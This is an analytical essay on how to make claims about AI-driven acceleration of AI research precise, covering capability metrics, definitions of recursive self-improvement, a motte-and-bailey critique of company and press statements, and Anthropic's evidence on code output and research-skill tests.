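# How to state claims about AI-driven research acceleration precisely enough to test them

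## What can speed up when AI helps to build AI

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, do this work at the frontier. They now give a good part of it to their own AI models, which write code, run experiments and help to analyse the results. Many people say that AI is therefore "accelerating" AI research. Some go further and say that recursive self-improvement, in the loose sense of AI contributing to better AI, has begun. Whether these claims are true depends on what the speaker thinks is getting faster and what they are comparing it with, and speakers often specify neither.

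### How a frontier model gets made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Making one begins with ideas, such as a change to the network's design, a better way of filtering training text, or a new kind of practice task. Someone codes the idea and tries it on a small model, since a full-size trial would cost far too much. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, sketch a typical month in which each of several teams does about one small training run a week, with even smaller warm-up runs in between to catch bugs. Ideas that do well go on to larger tests, and the best are used in the big training run that produces the new model. Staff then evaluate the model on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a known scoring method) and use what they learn to come up with the next ideas.

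AI speeds up some parts of this loop more than others. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine an AI that makes coding about 100 times as fast, and they estimate that overall algorithmic progress would be only about 5 times as fast, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to discuss the results and decide what to try next. They admit that the 5 is an educated guess, but these delays are a solid reason to expect a number far below 100.

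The inputs to AI research are researchers, data and computing power (compute). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) divides compute by use. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas, training compute to train the model itself, and inference compute to run the AI systems that assist researchers. The paper cites an estimate that in 2024, 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. An AI assistant can save researchers time and may help them use their experiment compute better, but it does not give them more of it.

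### Five quantities behind the word "faster"

The easiest speedup to notice is in time per task, as when a programmer who needed three hours for a job now needs one. In a survey by METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI tools. The same respondents estimated that the value of their work had changed by only 1.4 to 2 times, and METR had expected such a gap. One plausible reason is that when chores take less time, people do more of them, including ones that were hardly worth doing before.

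By productivity, economists usually mean output per worker, and the gain in it from AI is called uplift. Uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day into the company's software as in 2024. It said this was almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain, but that it still "indicates an acceleration". METR (2026) then estimated what the figure would imply for researchers if each line of code were as good and as concise as before. Under standard economic assumptions, every model it tried gave an uplift above 2, well below 8 because coding is only part of a researcher's job. A laboratory whose researchers each get twice as much done will not necessarily progress twice as fast if its experiment compute has not grown.

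The rate of algorithmic progress is how fast the methods themselves improve. It is usually measured by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a level that took 100 units of compute last year takes 25 this year, efficiency has risen fourfold. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Estimates for present-day training as a whole are higher and much less certain. A newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

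Calling these gains "algorithmic" also overstates the role of better algorithms. Epoch AI argues that much of the gain probably comes from better data, and that some of it depends on scale. In one set of experiments, the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at a small compute budget and 26 times as efficient at a budget thirty times larger. A company that only buys more chips can therefore appear to be inventing better methods when it is gaining efficiency by using an existing method at a larger scale. The published estimates also largely omit post-training, the later stage of training in which much recent work on reasoning has taken place.

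The rate of capability growth is how quickly finished models get better at tasks. It depends on both algorithms and training compute, so it can rise in a year with no new ideas if compute grows fast enough.

Economic effect comes last in the chain, and can mean a country's output or just the revenue of one AI company. Cunningham and colleagues take seriously the possibility of a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at optimising AI algorithms but the wider economy barely changes, because most valuable work calls for other abilities. Conversely, fast revenue growth is weak evidence that AI progress has sped up, since a company's sales can rise quickly because customers are only now adopting last year's model.

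### Two yardsticks for capability

Any single benchmark covers a narrow band of difficulty. Early models score near zero on it, and a few years later every model scores near the maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(C - D)\big)$$

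where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α a number for how steeply scores on that benchmark climb, and σ an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known results, in this case 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still end up on the same scale, provided enough other models connect them.

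Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Judging by the anchor points in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores about 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 about 150. The zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with those of models the reader knows. A single score also doesn't show how a model's ability varies between kinds of task. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their capability score predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index, the AECI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says he could not get a clear account of how it differs from the ECI. His best guess is that it includes more coding and more tasks in which the model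 acts as an agent.

A more basic difficulty, raised by Lewis (2026) in *General capability*, is that a claim about rates needs a scale on which every unit means the same amount of improvement, as every degree Celsius means the same amount of warming, and no measure of AI capability has one. This seems right, and it is a reason to be wary of claims like "AI is improving twice as fast". It is less of a problem for "the ECI is rising twice as fast", because that claim is about a published number and anyone can check it.

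*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the other common yardstick, the time horizon. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated reliability, usually 50%. METR pays skilled people to do a set of mostly software tasks and times them. The tasks in the original set took people from 1 second to around 30 hours. They included picking out a shell script in a list of file names (3 seconds), writing a program to convert data from one format to another (56 minutes) and speeding up a financial testing tool with custom code for graphics chips (8 hours). AI agents attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve of success rate against task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

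Models usually finish tasks much sooner than a person would, so a time horizon is not, as people often assume, how long an AI can work unsupervised. It also leaves out the mess of ordinary work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tasks that are self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. In May 2026, the same page carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A horizon also doesn't translate directly into research speed. One of the measure's developers, writing for METR (2026), pointed out that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an AI that needs half as many rescues will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each rescue will take more human time.

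The size of a speedup also depends on the unit used to measure it. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold in a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's revised figures from 2026, put the newer pace at about tenfold a year. That is nearly twice as fast when counted in doublings. Counted in hours, a model line that starts at one hour gains 9 hours in a year instead of 2.3, which is about four times as much. People who write that a time horizon is growing "twice as fast" are counting doublings, usually without saying so.

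### A jump, a speedup and an acceleration

Suppose a capability index stands at 100 and has always risen by 10 points a year. Three laboratories keep that pace for one more year, and then each starts using AI in its research. The figures below are invented.

| | End of year 1 | End of year 2 | End of year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace continues | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| One-off jump of 10 points | 110 | 130 | 140 |
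| Steady new rate of 20 a year | 110 | 130 | 150 |
| Rate goes 10, 20, 40 | 110 | 130 | 170 |

At the end of year 2, every laboratory stands at 130, having gained 20 points that year instead of its usual 10. A newspaper could report that AI progress is accelerating at any of them. A year later, the laboratory with the one-off jump is back to gaining 10 points a year, though it remains one year of work at the old pace ahead of where it would have been. The laboratory with the steady new rate has a speedup of 2, where speedup means the current rate of progress divided by a stated earlier rate. It accelerated once and then held its new rate. Only the laboratory in the last row has a rate that is still rising, which is what "acceleration" ought to mean. The cause is still unclear even there, since the company might have bought far more chips each year.

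Published work often mixes these up. Epoch AI's study of whether capabilities have accelerated fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It reported strong evidence of "acceleration" on three of the measures. The best fit on those three was a pair of straight lines, with a sudden jump between them and a slope two to three times steeper afterwards, which in the table's terms is a jump plus a speedup. But several curves that keep bending upward also fitted well, so the data do not rule out acceleration in the strict sense.

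*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the same ambiguity at Anthropic. From the publicly released models alone, one could argue for a single step up at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. Results from unreleased models made a faster rate the better reading. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* opens with a summary that describes the company as "accelerating AI development twice as fast as last year", which literally means that the acceleration has doubled. The article itself reports that development is going about twice as quickly, which is a speedup of 2.

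### Faster than what?

"Twice as fast as last year" compares the current rate of progress with a baseline, a past rate that somebody has measured. "Twice as fast as without AI" compares it with a counterfactual, the rate there would be now if AI were not helping. If a laboratory gained 10 points last year and 20 this year, but also hired heavily and bought chips, and would have gained 16 this year without AI, it is going twice as fast as last year but only 1.25 times as fast as it would without AI. AI's effect can also be larger than the change from last year. If good ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory that would have slipped from 10 points a year to 5 may stay at 10 because of AI, which means AI has doubled its pace even though it is going no faster than last year.

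A forecasting question from METR (2025) has a clear baseline, the pace of progress between 2018 and 2024. The question is whether there will be a two-year period before 2029 in which a year's worth of progress at that pace happens every four months, a speedup of 3. Progress means growth in effective compute, which is how much more computing power a team would have needed to match the newer model using the older model's algorithms. This measure combines the effects of better algorithms and bigger budgets, so the answer could be yes even if AI had contributed nothing and the companies had only spent more.

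The progress multiplier is the rate of algorithmic progress with AI help divided by the rate the same organisation would have without it. Under Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition, a multiplier of 5 means that one week of work with AI achieves as much as five weeks without it, if neither version of the organisation can scale up its compute significantly. Their "without AI" case excludes only systems from after 2024. The multiplier depends on which systems and uses are excluded. Developers also use earlier models to produce training data for later ones, and a ban that covered this would probably give a larger multiplier than a ban on coding assistants alone.

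No one can observe how fast the same laboratory would have worked without AI. The nearest substitute is an experiment in which people do some of their tasks with AI and some without. METR ran one in early 2025 with experienced open-source programmers, who took about 20% longer when they used AI. In August 2025 it began a larger experiment with newer tools, but METR (2026) reported that so many developers declined to take part, because they did not want to work without AI, that the results were no longer reliable. If the people who gain most from the tools stay away, the measured benefit will be too low.

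Honest estimates of how much AI speeds up AI development can differ widely when they measure different things. In November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported two of them. Employees who used the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Over roughly the past year, the company's index of model capability had grown at 1.9 times its rate before October 2025. Neither figure is a progress multiplier. The first is a self-reported estimate of output per worker, compared with a hypothetical present without AI, while the second is a measured change in how fast capability grew.

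## How the same words carry a modest claim and an alarming one

"Recursive self-improvement" has no unit of measurement, unlike these estimates, and people use the phrase both for something AI companies do every day and for something nobody has yet seen. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), a column from May, included both uses within a few lines. Anthropic said it was seeing AI help speed up AI research, which the column called recursive self-improvement. The column also reported that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, saw a better than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Both appeared under the headline "Intelligence explosion", an old term for a runaway rise in machine intelligence.

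### Where the phrase came from

The idea of recursive self-improvement is older than the phrase. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects the terms that nearly thirty publications have used for such ideas since Good. Most of the terms never spread beyond the publication that coined them, but "recursive self-improvement" did. Cunningham and colleagues trace it to a 2001 text by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who popularised the phrase and may have coined it.

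Yudkowsky used the phrase in a demanding sense, for a "seed AI" built to understand and rewrite itself, and he thought the true form would appear only once such a program had considerable general intelligence. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a 2008 blog post, he explained why a single round of self-improvement is not enough. A compiler translates code into instructions a computer can run. If it is good at making programs fast, someone can run it on its own code to make it faster too. But this works only once, because the faster compiler has nothing further to improve in itself. Yudkowsky compared this to buying a single bond. An investor who instead puts 80% of the interest from 5% bonds into more bonds keeps getting 4% richer every year, because each year's gain also earns interest.

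According to a summary of his December 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky expected a capable process turned on itself either to flatline or to go "FOOM", with almost no chance of anything that looks like ordinary human progress. AI companies now report progress that looks a lot like the middle case he thought unlikely. He could reply that people still do much of the work, so nobody has yet turned the process fully on itself.

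A commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias found a looser meaning more natural. The commenter pointed out that computers had been helping to design their successors for decades and did more of the work each time, and said the dramatic change would come when humans were no longer involved.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), separated the process from its possible outcome. In his account, an early AI designs a better version of itself, and this recursive self-improvement "might continue long enough" to end in an intelligence explosion. Other writers include the outcome in the definition. Cunningham quotes a 2026 paper by Tom Davidson and colleagues that describes recursive self-improvement as creating a feedback loop "leading to" an intelligence explosion, although the paper also works out the conditions under which that would happen. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI*,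 an earlier survey, begins with the complaint that people often use "self-improving" AI as "magic words" that explain everything.

### Three claims under one name

Most present uses of the phrase make one of these claims:

- **Feedback:** AI contributes to making better AI, by however much.
- **Successor:** an AI system designs and builds the next one without human help.
- **Runaway:** the feedback is so strong that each improvement makes the next one come faster, and progress keeps accelerating.

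The philosopher Toby Ord deliberately uses the phrase in the feedback sense. His definition covers everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, and it includes feedback that soon dies out. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and a fellow economist, Parker Whitfill, wrote that Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk also use the phrase this way, while the writer Nathan Lambert uses it in the runaway sense and Anthropic's report uses it in the successor sense. They decided not to use the phrase as a technical term because the different definitions had caused so much confusion.

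The three claims are not successive steps. An AI could build its successor unaided without setting off a runaway. Each generation might improve on the last by less and less, because good ideas get harder to find or there is too little computing power to test them. This is why Cunningham and colleagues reject Good's "unquestionably". A runaway could also begin while people are still doing part of the research. The economists' test for a runaway holds the number of human researchers fixed, but that number need not be zero.

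Whether an experiment from March 2026 counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. The AI researcher Karpathy released a setup called autoresearch, in which an AI agent runs experiments by itself to improve how a model is trained. Tobi Lütke, the head of Shopify, left it running overnight and reported 37 experiments and a 19% gain in performance. Fortune (2026) judged that this "wasn't quite" recursive self-improvement because the agent was not refining its own training, but it probably was by Ord's definition.

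### The motte and the bailey

In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, the philosopher Nicholas Shackel described a way of arguing that exploits this sort of looseness, and compared it to a motte-and-bailey castle. The motte was a mound with a stone tower on it, and the bailey was the pleasant land around it, protected only by a ditch. People wanted to live in the bailey, but they withdrew to the dank tower during a serious attack and went back out when the attackers gave up. In an argument, the bailey is the bold claim a speaker wants to make, and the motte is the dull one the speaker can defend.

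Shackel was criticising postmodernism, and *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014), a Slate Star Codex post that helped to popularise the idea, also took its first example from postmodernism. "Reality is socially constructed" can mean that people see the world through the categories of their society, which hardly anyone would deny. It can also mean that the only facts are the ones a society makes. Someone retreats to the tower when they argue for the radical version and then, when challenged, claim to have meant only the harmless one.

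With AI, the motte would be "AI tools help our researchers work faster", and the bailey would be "AI has begun to improve itself and will soon leave us behind".

Shackel later wrote on the blog Practical Ethics that a motte and bailey is a doctrine, meaning a body of claims, and not a fallacy. The basic fallacy it makes possible is "Motte, therefore Bailey", in which a speaker presents evidence for the dull claim as if it supported the bold one. This can only happen within an argument. If a journalist writes that AI is improving itself, and an engineer elsewhere says that it only helps with the coding, neither has reasoned badly. They may just be using the same phrase in different senses. But Shackel held that people who subscribe to the same doctrine are open to criticism if some of them push the bold claim while others protect it by defending the dull one. A company whose executives and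 policy papers use the phrase in different senses seems closer to this case than the journalist and the engineer do.

### What the companies wrote

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, set off much of the public argument in June 2026. Its subtitle refers to "progress toward recursive self-improvement". Favaro and Clark first say that Anthropic hands a growing share of AI development to AI systems, which speeds up its work. They then say that this trend, taken far enough and with enough compute, points to a system that could develop its own successor "fully autonomously". They call this recursive self-improvement, and in the next sentence they write, "We are not there yet". The evidence that follows, such as the growth in merged code, comes from a company where people still choose the direction.

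The text holds up rather well against the main charge. It defines its term, says that the condition has not been met, and warns that its best-known figure overstates the gain. It also includes a section on how it might be wrong. It describes three futures and presents as most likely the one in which AI does most of the work while humans still set research directions and judge results.

They are less careful in two places. They write several times of "full recursive self-improvement", though their own definition allows no partial kind, and the word "full" could lead readers to think that Anthropic already has one. More seriously, they say that even if Claude, Anthropic's model, never learns to judge which research is worth doing, a conservative reading of their evidence "still implies compounding acceleration", because each researcher can now steer far more work and Anthropic moves much faster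 than it did before it had good AI tools. Those reasons support a speedup, but it compounds only if each gain helps to produce the next, and a company can become much faster once without that.

A few days later, Clark (2026) distinguished two meanings of the phrase in his newsletter, *Import AI 460*. In the "maximalist" version, an AI system is smart enough to design its own successor autonomously. The "prosaic" version is a "compounding speedup" in the productivity of the AI laboratories, and he thought the evidence supported the idea that this had started at Anthropic. Within a week, Clark had endorsed both "we are not there yet" and the view that some basic form had begun. These statements don't conflict, because he specifies what he means each time. He also says that the evidence is not conclusive and that AI has yet to show the creativity behind the ideas that change a field. This is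 nearly the opposite of a motte and bailey, since he separates the two claims before anyone has challenged him.

The prosaic version is the problem, because it again includes the word "compounding". Clark's main evidence is an eightfold rise in merged code, which began in 2025 and became steeper in 2026. Favaro and Clark attribute the first upturn to AI agents that could run code and the second to agents that could work alone for longer. Two better tools in a row would produce the same curve whether or not anything was compounding. To show compounding, Anthropic would need evidence beyond the code figures that the earlier tool made the later one arrive sooner, which may well be true.

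OpenAI's policy proposal fits the motte-and-bailey pattern better. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published two days before Anthropic's report, says that OpenAI sees "early signs of recursive self-improvement", and explains the term as AI development "itself accelerated by AI". This is the feedback sense of the term, and it is easy to defend. OpenAI had already made a bolder-sounding claim in February. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) recounts that OpenAI presented its new model GPT-5.3-Codex as having helped to engineer itself. The passage quoted in support is largely about OpenAI's staff using Codex to do their research faster.

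Later in the proposal, OpenAI lists progress in recursive self-improvement among the risks that could end in catastrophe, alongside biological weapons and loss of control. It says the process makes it harder to be sure that humans can still understand and guide advanced AI, and may be the most important safety issue of the coming decade for that reason. Faster coding by researchers does not by itself threaten human control, so the worry makes sense mainly for the successor and runaway senses, neither of which OpenAI defines. A reader who accepts the early signs under the modest definition can slip into the alarming conclusion without noticing, though OpenAI never argues that the signs prove it.

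The definition was missing by September, when OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) referred to "our progress toward RSI", "rapid RSI" and "full RSI" without spelling out the acronym. Reporters supplied different definitions. Fortune (2026) defined RSI as AI designing and building the next generation of models "with little human intervention". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* described it as AI helping to develop more capable AI, which can then contribute to further advances. OpenAI was more careful about its measurements. It warned that research as a whole would probably speed up less than its figures for individual activities, and said that people still set the priorities.

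The press sometimes turns a company's modest claim into an alarming one. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) said Clark argued that recursive self-improvement was "the likely next step". Favaro and Clark had written that it could happen but was not inevitable, and they had called a future with humans still in charge of research the likely one.

### The same slide among sceptics

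Some sceptics make this mistake in reverse, concluding that nothing is speeding up because no AI has built a frontier successor unaided. AI can speed up research that still needs people, just as a factory can raise its output while still employing them. Nor does the economists' tentative finding that the feedback is still too weak to sustain an acceleration show that AI gives no speedup.

Published sceptics are mostly more careful than this. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes recursive self-improvement as a loop that continues "ad infinitum" once it begins. It calls the prospect distant, but acknowledges in the same paragraph that today's systems increasingly multiply human productivity. The article also quotes Arun Rao of UCLA, who expects recursive self-improvement to take longer than Anthropic does, and Matthew Barnett, co-founder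 of Mechanize, who points to shortages of data and compute. Neither of them denies that AI is speeding up research now.

The article still moves too quickly from its definition to its political conclusions. It calls a pause in AI research a bad idea and the fears behind it unrealistic at best. There may be good arguments for that view, but the remoteness of an endless loop isn't one. If AI made research three times as fast under full human direction, no machine would have built its successor, but governments would still have only a third of the time to respond to each advance.

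People can also dismiss the subject by choosing the weakest definition and then pointing out that it is trivial. Cunningham and colleagues correctly note that almost any technology in history could be described as contributing to its own improvement. Feedback alone is therefore no reason for excitement, but the feedback in AI could still be unusually strong or getting stronger.

### What a trend argument needs

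Anthropic has a reasonable defence against the charge of "Motte, therefore Bailey". If AI does a bigger share of AI research every year, it's natural to ask when it will do all the research, and evidence about the share so far is relevant. Favaro and Clark argue this way when they say the trend "points to" an AI that builds its successor. An argument from a trend is legitimate as long as something connects the observed part of the trend to the part not yet observed.

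The successor claim depends on the premise that AI will take over the work humans still do, as it took over the rest. At Anthropic this work is mainly a matter of "research taste", the judgement of which problems matter and which results to trust. Favaro and Clark suggest that taste may be one more ability that AI lacks for a time and then acquires, like explaining why a joke is funny, and they have some early evidence that Claude is getting better at choosing the next step in a research project. They also admit that it is "genuinely unclear" whether current methods can give AI this ability. If they can't, the automation share, meaning the fraction of AI research that AI does or leads, could rise to 99% and stay there.

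The runaway claim needs a premise about how strongly each improvement in AI contributes to the next. The philosopher David Chalmers stated one version in 2010 as the "proportionality thesis": increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. This is not quite enough, because the next improvement may also be harder to find. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes both factors in its condition for self-amplification, which begins when a small improvement in AI's research ability adds enough to future research productivity to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress. On this account, an AI does not cross the threshold just by reaching a particular level of intelligence.

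Suppose a laboratory improves its model by 10 points, and the better model helps it find 8 more that it would otherwise have missed, after allowing for the extra difficulty. If each gain continues to produce another 80% as large, the next is 6.4 points, and the total never exceeds 50. If the first 10 points led to 12 more in a second laboratory, the next gain would be 14.4, and the gains would keep growing as long as the ratio held. AI contributes to better AI in both laboratories, and they would look similar after one round.

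A rising automation share therefore can't establish a runaway by itself. Anyone arguing for a runaway also has to show that the feedback is above the threshold, or that it is strengthening and there is good reason to expect it to keep strengthening. Yudkowsky saw that this was a question about returns, and in *New report* (2013) he invited economists to work on it.

### Who benefits from the ambiguity

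Critics have noticed that the bold meaning is good for business. DeepLearning.AI's article quotes Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, who found "some marketing" in Anthropic's report, along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs". Technology analyst Michael Spencer observed that the latest very large seed investments had gone to start-ups working on this trend. Fortune (2026) pointed out in June that Anthropic, valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to go public while urging an industry-wide pause. DeepLearning.AI wrote that science-fiction scenarios may work well for someone who wants to frighten people or get their money. It has its own interests, since it teaches people to build AI and wants the technology to improve as quickly as possible.

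On his weblog, Willison (2026) quoted a complaint about power from the AI researcher Jeremy Howard. Howard argued that if a laboratory has the best model and wants to slow recursive self-improvement, it should stop using that model for its own frontier research and let everyone else use it. He thought Anthropic was doing the reverse and increasing its lead.

Anthropic says that pausing alone would achieve little beyond changing who is in front. It asked for the option of a pause, and said it expected to slow down or stop temporarily if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Clark said he published because of the subject's "existential importance", and thought the best way to start was to be open about what Anthropic was seeing. None of this disproves the charge of marketing, since warning that a product may soon be able to build its own successor also advertises the product. But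 a company interested only in advertising would have had little reason to say that its most impressive number was too high.

OpenAI likewise says it wants to inform the public and that no one company should decide the pace of AI. Its June proposal would require developers to track and disclose their progress toward recursive self-improvement. It would also override state laws on the same risks, and it would not let the federal evaluator block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that some of the most important requirements depend on methods that don't exist yet, including any metric for recursive self-improvement. Until such a metric exists, each company will have to decide for itself which of the three claims its progress reports are about.

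## The view that AI is already speeding up its own development

People who hold this view say that AI already makes research faster, and that newer models help more than older ones. Nearly all the evidence for this modest claim comes from inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Clark told Axios in May 2026 that he saw a trend in which, "if anything, the speed will accelerate further".

The best argument for this view rests on what AI researchers do most days. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that ideas on the scale of the Transformer come years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If most progress comes from this routine, an AI can speed up progress without having a great idea, just by doing the routine work faster.

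Anthropic gives an example in which Claude, itself a product of earlier training, helped keep later training running. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tried one setting at a time on the running jobs. In about two hours it found the debugging flag that caused the crash, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days of work.

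So the loop exists, at least occasionally. To show that it matters, the companies have published figures on code, tests of Claude's research skill, an index of automation, and records of how heavily their researchers use AI agents.

### Who writes the code, and how much of it

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have also quoted 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is probably too low for merged lines, since Anthropic says that its tracking misses some of Claude's work and that the lines it can't credit to Claude include files that other software generated.

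Simple arithmetic supports this. If output per engineer has grown eightfold since 2024 and Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% would be 1.6 times what the typical engineer merged in 2024. That would mean Anthropic's engineers now type 60% more code by hand than they did before they had a coding agent, which is hard to believe.

The 80% figure is good evidence that Claude writes most of the code, but it doesn't show who decided what to write or whether anyone saved time. An engineer who used to spend an hour writing a program may now spend that hour explaining it to Claude and checking the result.

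The eightfold figure is closer to a speed, because it compares output per person at two dates. But Anthropic's report is inconsistent about the earlier date. Its introduction compares today's output with 2021-2025, and its body compares it with 2024. Output per engineer had already begun to climb in 2025, so today's output can't be eight times both. The 2024 comparison fits Anthropic's chart better, since output was flat from 2021 to 2024.

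AI can also inflate the count by using more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, programmers' finished changes were somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use AI. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR, took a middle value of 1.83, which would cut the eightfold rise to about 4.4. But Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the increase. At the end of 2025, code per person was 2.5 times its old level, and AI was already writing most of the code by then. The figure rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after, yet the newer models don't seem to write much longer code for the same job than the ones they replaced.

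The simplest of Kwa's models turns extra code into uplift per researcher:

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

Here M is the ratio of code output with AI to code output before it, β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI, and U is the uplift. If β is one half, 8 times the code gives an uplift of about 2.8, and 4.4 times gives about 2.1. The model assumes that AI helps only with coding, which pushes the estimate down, and that people only write code worth their time, which pushes it up. Kwa's colleagues at METR say they have generated a lot of code they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between tasks in a project.

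Anthropic says it doesn't reward anyone for lines of code, so its staff have no obvious reason to write more than they need. It also reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude did the grading, and the mix of tasks changes from month to month, but a rise that large is unlikely to be entirely noise. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is about as good now, though not all agree. Together, the code figures are fairly strong evidence that Anthropic's engineers get more done than they did in 2024, but much weaker evidence of how quickly Claude itself improves.

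### Two tests of research skill

Heavy use of AI can't inflate the results of a test that always starts from the same code. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

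Anthropic warns that the size of these multiples depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and cautions against reading them as speedups of real training. The multiples also differ far more than the time saved. If the original code took 100 minutes to run, Opus 4 would cut that by two thirds, to about 33 minutes, and Mythos Preview would cut it to about 2. Specialists have probably spent years improving the code that trains frontier models, which would leave far less inefficiency to remove.

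Anthropic calls Claude "superhuman" at this kind of work. That may be true, but the human benchmark is for a few hours' effort, and a person with a month might achieve much more than a fourfold improvement. The comparison between Claude models is sounder because they all started from the same code. It supports the claim that Claude has become far better at improving a program when someone else has set the goal and a computer can score the result.

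The same limit applies to a more ambitious experiment from April. Anthropic had Claude agents study whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and let them design all the experiments. The goal was to close the gap between how well the weak supervisor performed alone and how well the strong model performed when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while the agents closed 97% using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

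Choosing what to try next is harder to score, so Anthropic built a test from its own researchers' mistakes. It picked 129 moments when a researcher took a detour while working with Claude on an open-ended problem, all from sessions between January and March 2026. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview, in April, 64% of the time.

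These results don't show that Claude drew level with human researchers in November and has since overtaken them, because Anthropic chose only moments when the researcher had gone wrong. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a researcher goes wrong in a quarter of decisions and makes strong ones otherwise, the model would have the better idea in about 31% of cases (64% of the first group and 20% of the second), so a laboratory that let it make every decision would probably do worse.

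Anthropic ran the second set to check whether the judge was biased towards Claude. The low score is reassuring, but a subtler bias remains. The judge had information showing that the researcher's choice had led nowhere. Nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so it only had to look sensible in hindsight. The sample is also small, and the gain from 51% to 64% comes to about 17 moments.

Still, the test gives this view some support, because newer models seem to give better advice when a researcher is about to waste time. Even a model that is right less often than the researcher can help, as long as the researcher can recognise a better suggestion. Anthropic calls the result an "early signal", which seems about right.

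### How Anthropic measures automation

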